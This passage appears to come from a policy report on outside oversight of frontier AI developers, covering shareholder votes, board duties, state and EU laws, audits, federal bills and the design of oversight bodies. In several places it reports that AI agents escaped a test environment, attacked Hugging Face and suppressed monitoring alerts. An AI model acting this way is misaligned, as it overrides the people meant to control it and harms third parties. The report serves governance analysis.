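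The comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could decide before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has also questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to vote on advisory proposals (Antweil, 2025, *SEC To Defer To Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*). A developer that wants shareholders to keep this option could write the current thresholds into its charter, which the board can't change alone.

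### Votes against directors

Anyone with voting shares can vote against a director. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the board can decline the offer. John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won 85% of the vote in 2026 and an estimated 54% without the Class B votes. Voting against directors gives shareholders less influence at Anthropic, where the trust elects most directors, and at the OpenAI company, where the Foundation appoints all of them.

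Taylor, Kehoe and Bolger (2026) observe in *Minerva Proxy Update* that, with fewer proposals on the ballot, investors increasingly use votes on directors to express concerns about oversight. About 18% of votes at the oil company BP went against its chair after the company excluded a climate proposal. But Sandra Peterson, who chairs Microsoft's governance committee, received 96.78% support despite a campaign against her over another excluded proposal. A director may also not know why shareholders voted against them. Investors who want outside evaluators should say so before the vote and oppose the director whose committee is responsible for AI.

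Many funds follow the advice of ISS or Glass Lewis, and Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) finds that voting results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. ISS supported the 2025 human rights proposal at Microsoft, but Glass Lewis opposed it. Since 2025, Glass Lewis' policy has been to consider opposing directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. That policy might not cover a disaster that hurt only other people.

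Proxy advisers' influence may shrink. President Trump signed an order on proxy advisers in December 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, 2026). JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using outside advisers in 2026. Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same house recommendation in 2027 and to tailor its advice to each one. Campaigners will increasingly have to persuade each large fund separately.

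Norway's state fund wants company boards to take responsibility for AI. The asset manager abrdn wants companies with significant exposure to AI to disclose evidence of robust oversight, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* (2024). The largest American funds are harder to persuade. In 2024 Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies.

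### Lawsuits over failed oversight

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to oversee its central risks. The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referring patients. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

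For years almost every such claim failed early. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for monitoring food safety, although it was essential to the business. In 2021 a similar claim went ahead against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

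A shareholder with a small holding can usually sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed. Settlements can still change how a board works. In 2025 Alphabet settled a case about its antitrust violations by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. By contrast, a shareholder proposal to give an existing committee responsibility for AI won 3.73% of the vote.

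To apply the duty to AI safety, shareholders would first have to show that safety is a central risk. That should be easy if the developer's prospectus warns of catastrophe. Identifying a law that the company broke would be harder. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for bad business risks, and in 2022 they dismissed a claim over a huge hack of the software company SolarWinds partly for this reason. A law like California's, which requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, would make a claim more plausible.

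Shareholders would also have to prove bad faith. Suppose an outside evaluator warns the board in March that AI agents are escaping their test environment. A claim could succeed if the minutes show that directors read the warning and did nothing until an attack in September, but it would probably fail if they ordered a repair that turned out to be inadequate. Shareholders can ask to see records before suing, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so warnings that stay in engineers' messages will be hard to use.

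An oversight body can make the duty more effective by sending dated findings to every director, so that none could later claim ignorance. Directors might try to avoid such reports, but *Marchand* makes that risky too. Companies can also incorporate outside Delaware. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

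### Conditions set by investors and lenders

Investors and lenders have the most power before they hand over their money. They can ask for a board seat, regular safety reports or an annual outside audit, and make it a term of a contract that a court will enforce. Only those who provide large sums can do this, and a developer with plenty of other offers can refuse.

OpenAI's history shows how strong a funding condition can be. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. That condition served investors, who wanted a more conventional company. No major investor or lender appears to have made its funding conditional on outside safety checks.

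A lender could raise the interest rate if a developer missed its audit. On a $10 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost the developer $25 million a year, which is too little to make it delay a valuable release. A right to demand early repayment would give the lender much more leverage, though it might hesitate to use that right if doing so could bankrupt the developer.

### Are shareholders suited to this role?

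Shareholders have a good reason to press for safety when harm is likely to affect the company itself. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholder activists on the issue for years. Investors might have saved a lot of money if they had listened to those activists.

Large index funds have a further reason to press for outside oversight, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each, and a hasty release earns one developer $10 billion but costs the other companies $30 billion. The fund gains $0.5 billion and loses $1.5 billion, while a founder whose wealth is all in the developer bears none of the loss.

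But shareholders also profit from speed, and they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose an early release would add $50 billion to the value of a $1 trillion developer, but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders have a 99% chance of gaining $50 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, so on average they gain about $39.5 billion. The average loss to everyone else is $200 billion. A well-informed shareholder who cared only about returns would vote for the release.

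Investors' behaviour so far gives little reassurance. They helped bring Altman back in 2023 after OpenAI's board fired him. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that Anthropic's duty to the public could make some investors value its shares less. At Alphabet in 2026, about 38% of outside shareholders' votes supported a report on training data, which can lead to expensive copyright claims, but only about 12% supported board oversight of AI's effects on human rights. The two proposals differed in other ways, but the gap is what we would expect if investors mainly fear losses to the company.

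Campaigners will probably do best with requests that cost the company little and help protect it in court, such as naming its external auditor, publishing a summary of the findings and recording how the board responded. Few shareholders are likely to support letting outsiders veto a profitable release, even when the public has a strong interest in such a veto.

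## Law and public enforcement as a route to adoption

A developer can't opt out of the law in a place where it wants customers, whereas it can refuse to sign a voluntary commitment, and founders with enough votes can defeat any shareholder proposal. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and contain much less about giving outsiders access.

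| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
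| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Duty to publish | Summaries of safety documents where needed; full versions go to the EU's AI Office | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus an audit summary |
| Duty to report incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
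| Duty to admit outside evaluators | Yes, for those who sign the code, with two exceptions | None; must disclose how far it used them | None; same disclosure | None apart from the auditor; same disclosure |
| Duty to be audited | None | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

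The number of operations measures the computing power used to train a model. Only a handful of models have passed the American threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some guides still give the old figures. All three states now define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

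The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion on revenue of $68 billion.

The state laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company writes it there. This makes the laws more useful than the fines suggest. If a framework bars the release of a major model until an outside evaluator has reported, releasing it earlier breaks the law. The developer can still remove the promise, and it then has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, by which time the model may be on sale. A clause in the framework requiring notice before any weakening would help, because skipping the notice would itself be a violation.

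### Incidents the laws may miss

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives this four meanings, which New York and Illinois share:

- harm on the scale of a catastrophe
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

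Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The break-in would therefore count only under the last heading, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this exclusion applies, although the agents were taking a security test, not a test of whether they would deceive the company. A legislature could avoid that argument by requiring a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage. The public will learn little from the reports, since the states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

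California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Neither state includes outside evaluators among these recipients, so these clauses would not have covered Korbak's contact with METR. Illinois also leaves out the auditor that its law requires. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

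### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers to test models that pose systemic risks, but lets them do the testing themselves. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further by including terms on outside evaluation in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they obey the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

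Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of its risk assessment, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

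Both exceptions are sensible, since a minor update doesn't need a full review and a company can't hire qualified experts if there are none. But the developer decides whether they apply. In subjects such as biological weapons, where only one or two organisations may be qualified, developers could use the second exception often. Publishing the call, the number of replies and the reasons for rejecting each one would make that exception harder to abuse.

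After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules, which is the "safe harbour" that outside researchers have asked for elsewhere.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand documents, test models itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No American state has comparable inspection powers under its AI law.

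### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. For instance, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture. The developer picks the auditor and can replace it the next year, and the act sets no cooling-off period for the people who carry out the audit.

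Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may require them to read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. An auditor with no notes would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the act's obligations. Under the act's text, however, the audit covers only the section on frameworks, model reports and public statements, along with the company's internal controls. It does not cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers.

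The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. It makes the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them. State officials can ask for the report, but the act guarantees them only a redacted copy. Giving the attorney general the full version would let someone outside the company judge whether the redactions were fair. The act already exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so this would not expose the company's secrets.

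The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to private auditors making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues instead that the profession the act describes does not exist.

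The auditors mostly have to decide whether a developer did what its framework promised, rather than whether a model is safe. This is closer to ordinary auditing, which weakens the objection and makes the job feasible in 2028. But it also means a developer with a vague framework would probably pass easily.

New York is relying on public staff instead. Large developers must register with DIGIT, a new state office, by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law's text, available from the New York State Senate, requires developers to publish and report information,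 but these duties don't entitle the office or the centre to test an unreleased model, so they will need the developer's consent to do that.

### Licensed verifiers

Another proposal is for the state to license private organisations to check developers. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out a version in 2019. Government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them.

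California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted the idea. Under the original bill, the attorney general would license the verifiers, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. A certified developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

Supporters argue that this protection gives companies a reason to volunteer, and that a verifier can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. The main objection is that injured people could lose their case because a verifier was careless. Competition between verifiers makes this more likely. If one verifier needs six weeks for testing and another two, and both certificates give the same protection in court, most developers will choose the second. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, but they still reported falsely while factories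 could choose them. A licence would do more good if a public body assigned the verifier, and if courts treated a certificate as evidence of care but not as enough to settle the case.

OpenAI has called on California to require independent audits. A company that already pays for outside evaluators has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to want this, because a legal requirement makes its rivals pay too. The commercial motive is not an argument against the requirement, which removes the advantage a developer gains by refusing oversight while its competitors accept it.

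### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced models. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that ignored one violation for a year could owe $365 million, compared with at most $3 million for a violation in Illinois. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

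Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main bill in the House. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The spending test matters because a well-funded developer with few sales can still build a dangerous model but would be exempt from the state laws' heaviest duties.

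Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the amount didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an "imminent" risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could stop the model.

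Critics objected most to the conditions for suspension. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) overstates this limit when it concludes that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people, because the duties to test and publish would still apply. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the language resembles California's.

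But California uses those numbers to define the risks a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to limit when a court may act. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model can guide an amateur through making a virus that could kill thousands, but nobody is known to be trying to make one. A judge might well decide that this risk is foreseeable but not imminent, and by the time it is imminent, suspending the model might be too late.

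thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also collects other reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways: it gives officials little power to write detailed rules, and it weakens their emergency power to shut a model down. He thinks it is better on auditors' access to information and on employing them continuously.

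Bullock also gives the best argument for the weaker powers: a president could abuse stronger ones against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against such abuse. That protection doesn't also require the danger to be imminent, because a judge could just as easily ask whether the evidence of danger was sound.

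Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a discussion draft and left out some things the company wants. He said the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thinks it fixes details but misses the main problem. Still, the test Cimino describes is better than the one in the draft, and Congress could write it into the bill.

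### Who should do the inspecting?

These laws and bills differ on who should check a developer: a government inspector, a private auditor with a public licence, or an auditor the developer picks.

Government inspectors have a legal right to enter and don't depend on the developer for business. They can compare companies, see classified information about threats and act on what they find. But governments struggle to pay enough to hire experts, and bank examiners with strong legal powers have still let serious problems drag on. A government could also use inspections to punish a company it dislikes, or call them off for one it favors.

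Licensed auditors can pay market salaries and are further from politics than a government department. A regulator can also withdraw a bad auditor's licence. But licensing requires standards, and for AI there is little agreement on what they should contain. If the standards are demanding, only a few firms may qualify, and a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a licence from one of them.

Letting companies choose their own auditors is the quickest option to set up. Illinois could pass its law without first building an agency, and developers will have had 18 months to prepare. But this option also gives auditors the weakest incentive to report accurately, as the audits of Gujarat's factories showed.

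The best arrangement seems to be licensed auditors assigned by a public body and paid through a levy, with a small government team that repeats some of their tests. The team wouldn't need to match a developer's whole safety staff. If it rechecked one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor that cut corners on every audit would have a 67% chance of getting caught within five audits (1 − 0.8^5). Until such a system exists, a state could improve, at little cost, on letting developers choose their own auditors. It could keep a list of approved auditors and let the developer reject one name but not pick the auditor.

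### The risk that federal law cancels state duties

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. Companies reasonably object to following different state rules. The same event could require a report within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, on different forms. A single national standard would be easier to follow, and it could reach developers that a state has trouble suing.

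Congress could replace the stronger state duties with weaker national ones. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress had passed it in 2026, the Illinois audit might never have happened. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so critics had reason to ask whether its own draft was strong enough. Cimino has since said that the company will revise the wording to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

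The Trump administration has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but Illinois passed its law anyway.

Illinois also has a good way to reduce duplication. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the Illinois law, and one that breaks the federal rule counts as breaking the Illinois law. Congress could do something similar by letting a federal duty replace a state one only when the federal duty is in force and at least as strict. A federal law with an expiry date should also restore the old state duties when it ends, because developers could otherwise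 be left with neither set of rules.

### Oversight ordered after a violation

Courts and agencies can also impose an outside overseer on a company that has broken the law or settles a case. A monitor usually watches how the company carries out the order and reports to the court or agency. An assessor checks a particular programme, such as privacy or security, at fixed intervals.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has twice ordered outside assessments of Facebook, which allows a rough comparison. The first order, in 2012, required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, even though its review covered the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an app. The privacy lawyer Megan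 Gray argued in 2018 that assessments under FTC orders often relied on claims by managers of the company being assessed.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order lasting 20 years. It had several parts that an AI developer's overseers would recognise:

- The FTC must approve the assessor, who has to gather evidence and not rely mainly on management's statements.
- The assessor reports to a privacy committee of independent directors.
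- Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes, can't remove those directors on his own.
- Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, and a false certificate can bring civil or criminal penalties.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did too little to change how Facebook made money. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had violated the order, and cited weaknesses that the second assessor had found in its privacy programme. That the assessor reported these problems was an improvement on 2017, but they had persisted for years after the order. The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta called this a political stunt and fought it in court.

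That proposal is the part most worth copying for AI. An assessor has far more influence over a release if the company needs their written confirmation before launch than if the assessor only files a report every two years. An order could include this condition from the start, which would avoid a fight over adding it later.

Companies often resist monitors. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with competition law. Apple objected to his fees of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview executives, but lost on appeal. In 2015 the Justice Department agreed to end the monitoring, saying that Apple had never embraced a cooperative relationship with Bromwich but had put a meaningful compliance programme in place. A monitor can therefore achieve something without the company's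 goodwill, as long as a judge is ready to enforce access.

The public may never see what a monitor finds. In 2017, for example, an appeals court blocked the release of a monitor's report on money-laundering controls at the bank HSBC. An order for an AI developer should require a public version of each report and let the judge, not the company, settle disputed redactions. The order should end only when the company has passed a set of tests, because a fixed end date encourages the company to wait for it to expire.

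### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

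The state's two claims rest on older, general laws. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to oversee the company.

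The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. If each misleading statement to a user counts, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

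Court orders would probably change OpenAI more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Someone has to check that these controls work. A judge could appoint an outside monitor to do this, or a settlement could require one. Bonta's office already meets regularly with OpenAI's executives under the 2025 agreement, but a monitor would see the test environment itself.

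OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since. Other developers have had similar incidents, although none is known to have been as serious. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

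The case could lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to write less down and keep evaluators out, because much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. To counter this, penalties could be lower for incidents a developer reported promptly and let outsiders investigate, and higher for incidents it hid. This would be better than immunity for anything a company discloses, which would let it escape every penalty by confessing.

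### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It plans to send demands to other organisations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

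The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a developer that advertised outside checks it had not allowed, even where no AI law required them. If the FTC found deception, a settlement could require an assessor, as Facebook's did. This process would probably be slow. In Facebook's case, more than a year passed between the first reports about Cambridge Analytica and the 2019 settlement, and developers now release several models in that time.

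## Introducing the body step by step and checking that it works

Courts and regulators usually impose an overseer after something has gone wrong. A developer that sets up an oversight body by choice can plan the work, and the order matters because each step depends on what was settled in the one before.

### The order of work

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What goes wrong out of order |
|---|---|---|
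| 1. Name the decisions the body will oversee | Its powers, members and budget depend on them | Candidates can't tell what they are joining |
| 2. Publish a draft charter | Critics need a text to correct | People send general opinions about AI |
| 3. Consult | Changes cost little before anyone has signed a contract | Critics can only accept the finished body or attack it |
| 4. Appoint members through an outside panel | The panel can match people to a known job | With no mandate to discuss, the public argues about the members |
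| 5. Secure the money | Members can say what staff and tests they need | If payment follows the first review, members know a harsh one could cost them their budget |
| 6. Agree access | Members with technical knowledge know what to ask for | A pilot covers only what the developer hands over |
| 7. Run a pilot on a past decision | Mistakes delay no product | Members learn their procedures during a live dispute |
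| 8. Publish the result | Outsiders can judge the body before it gains stronger powers | Nobody outside knows whether the pilot went well |
| 9. Make the powers hard to revoke | The pilot has exposed the worst faults in the charter | Too early, and the faults become permanent; too late, and the developer can cancel the body after its first objection |

Similarly, hiring auditors before there are criteria, as the White House accord's deadlines allow, leaves them with nothing to audit against.

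Some steps can overlap. Good candidates will ask about funding, so the draft charter should promise a minimum budget. Facebook (now Meta) committed $130 million to the Oversight Board's trust before it had named any members.

### How Facebook prepared its board

Facebook published a draft charter for its oversight board in January 2019, built around 11 questions with a suggested answer to each. According to Facebook (2019), more than 650 people from 88 countries then attended workshops and other meetings, and 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. Many of the meetings were in effect a pilot of the board before it had any members. Participants acted as board members and decided some of the company's hardest past cases, including whether to remove a list that accused male academics of abuse.

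Facebook published the final charter in September with *Capturing Feedback* (2019), which presented the draft alongside the comments on it and the company's reasons for the final text, so participants could see how the company had responded to their advice. One critic still found the consultation "not nearly iterative enough, nor transparent enough" to give the board legitimacy.

Many participants wanted an outside committee to choose the first members. Others replied that Facebook would then be "picking the pickers". A developer that uses an outside nominating panel has the same problem, but can reduce it by listing in the draft charter the institutions that will choose the panel, so that people can object to them before any candidate's name is public.

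Facebook also drafted the board's detailed rules itself. In the press call transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), Brent Harris, its director of governance, said it would be unfair to make new members spend their first months writing rules. That is reasonable if the members can reject rules they don't like, so they should vote on them at their first meeting.

Facebook's Oversight Board took almost two years to prepare. Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan in November 2018, and the company hoped to name members by the end of 2019. It later postponed this to allow more time to consider candidates (Harris, 2019, *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*). The board began accepting cases in October 2020. A developer that releases a model every three months would release seven in that time, so it needs a shorter timetable and a smaller consultation.

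### Google's council of 2019

Google began by naming the members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It announced the eight people on 26 March 2019 and planned for them to meet four times that year. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) introduced each member and promised a report on their discussions. But he described their task only as considering challenges such as facial recognition and fairness, and did not explain how Google had chosen them or what it would do with their advice.

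Within days Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat, saying the council was not the right forum for him. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that more than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics objected to her views on LGBTQ rights and immigration. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, which had never met.

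MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong with Google's AI ethics council. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, criticised Google for not publishing its selection criteria and doubted that four meetings a year could change a product. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted such a group to have the authority to reject projects. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position".

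One of the members, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, thought the council's closure was a loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that the council would have spent a whole day of its first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's proposed policy on face recognition. She says Google wanted outspoken people who thought differently from its staff, and never intended them to control the company.

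The council had a worthwhile first task, but Google had not told the public about it, so people judged the council mostly by its members. A published mandate might not have saved the council, because many employees objected to James herself. But consulting on selection criteria could have revealed that objection before Google invited anyone. A rule on removing members would also have given Google a way to answer the petition without giving in or closing the council. Because Google had promised no budget or notice period, closing it was the easiest choice.

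### A checklist for the charter

If a charter leaves any of these subjects out, the developer will probably settle it later, in the middle of a dispute.

| Subject | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Scope | Each type of decision the body reviews, including changes to safety thresholds and tests of unreleased models |
| Powers | The trigger, deadline and vote for each power, and the date it begins |
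| Members | Their number, expertise, hours, pay and length of term |
| Conflicts of interest | Which ties bar a candidate and which require recusal |
| Appointment | Which institutions choose the panel, and who fills a seat after 60 days if the panel hasn't |
| Removal | Specific grounds, the vote required and a right of appeal |
| Money | The amount, the payment dates and the notice the developer must give before it stops paying |
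| Access | The records, models and staff members can reach, and who rules on a refusal |
| Staff contact | Written permission for employees to speak to members in private |
| Publication | What the body publishes and when, and who rules on redactions |
| Missed deadlines | What follows if the developer is late, and if the body is |
| Amendment | Whose consent each kind of change needs |
| Evaluation | Who checks the body, when, and by which measures |
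| Closure | A year's notice, a final public report and a safe place for the records |

### How fast to phase in powers

A new body will make mistakes, and a mistaken veto does a lot of harm, so it makes sense to add powers gradually. At first, users could appeal to Facebook's board only if the company had removed their own posts, because its systems weren't ready for other appeals.

The body should have the powers to inspect, publish and require a reply as soon as members have agreed access. Misusing these powers does limited damage, and without them nobody can tell whether the body is ready for stronger ones. The power to delay a release can come after the pilot. A veto can wait until the body has reviewed three or four live releases, unless the developer expects a much more dangerous model before then.

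Each power should start on a fixed date, to avoid the kind of uncertainty there was over when Anthropic's trust became entitled to elect a majority of directors. The body could ask for more time if it isn't ready, but the developer should have no right to postpone the date.

### Making the powers last

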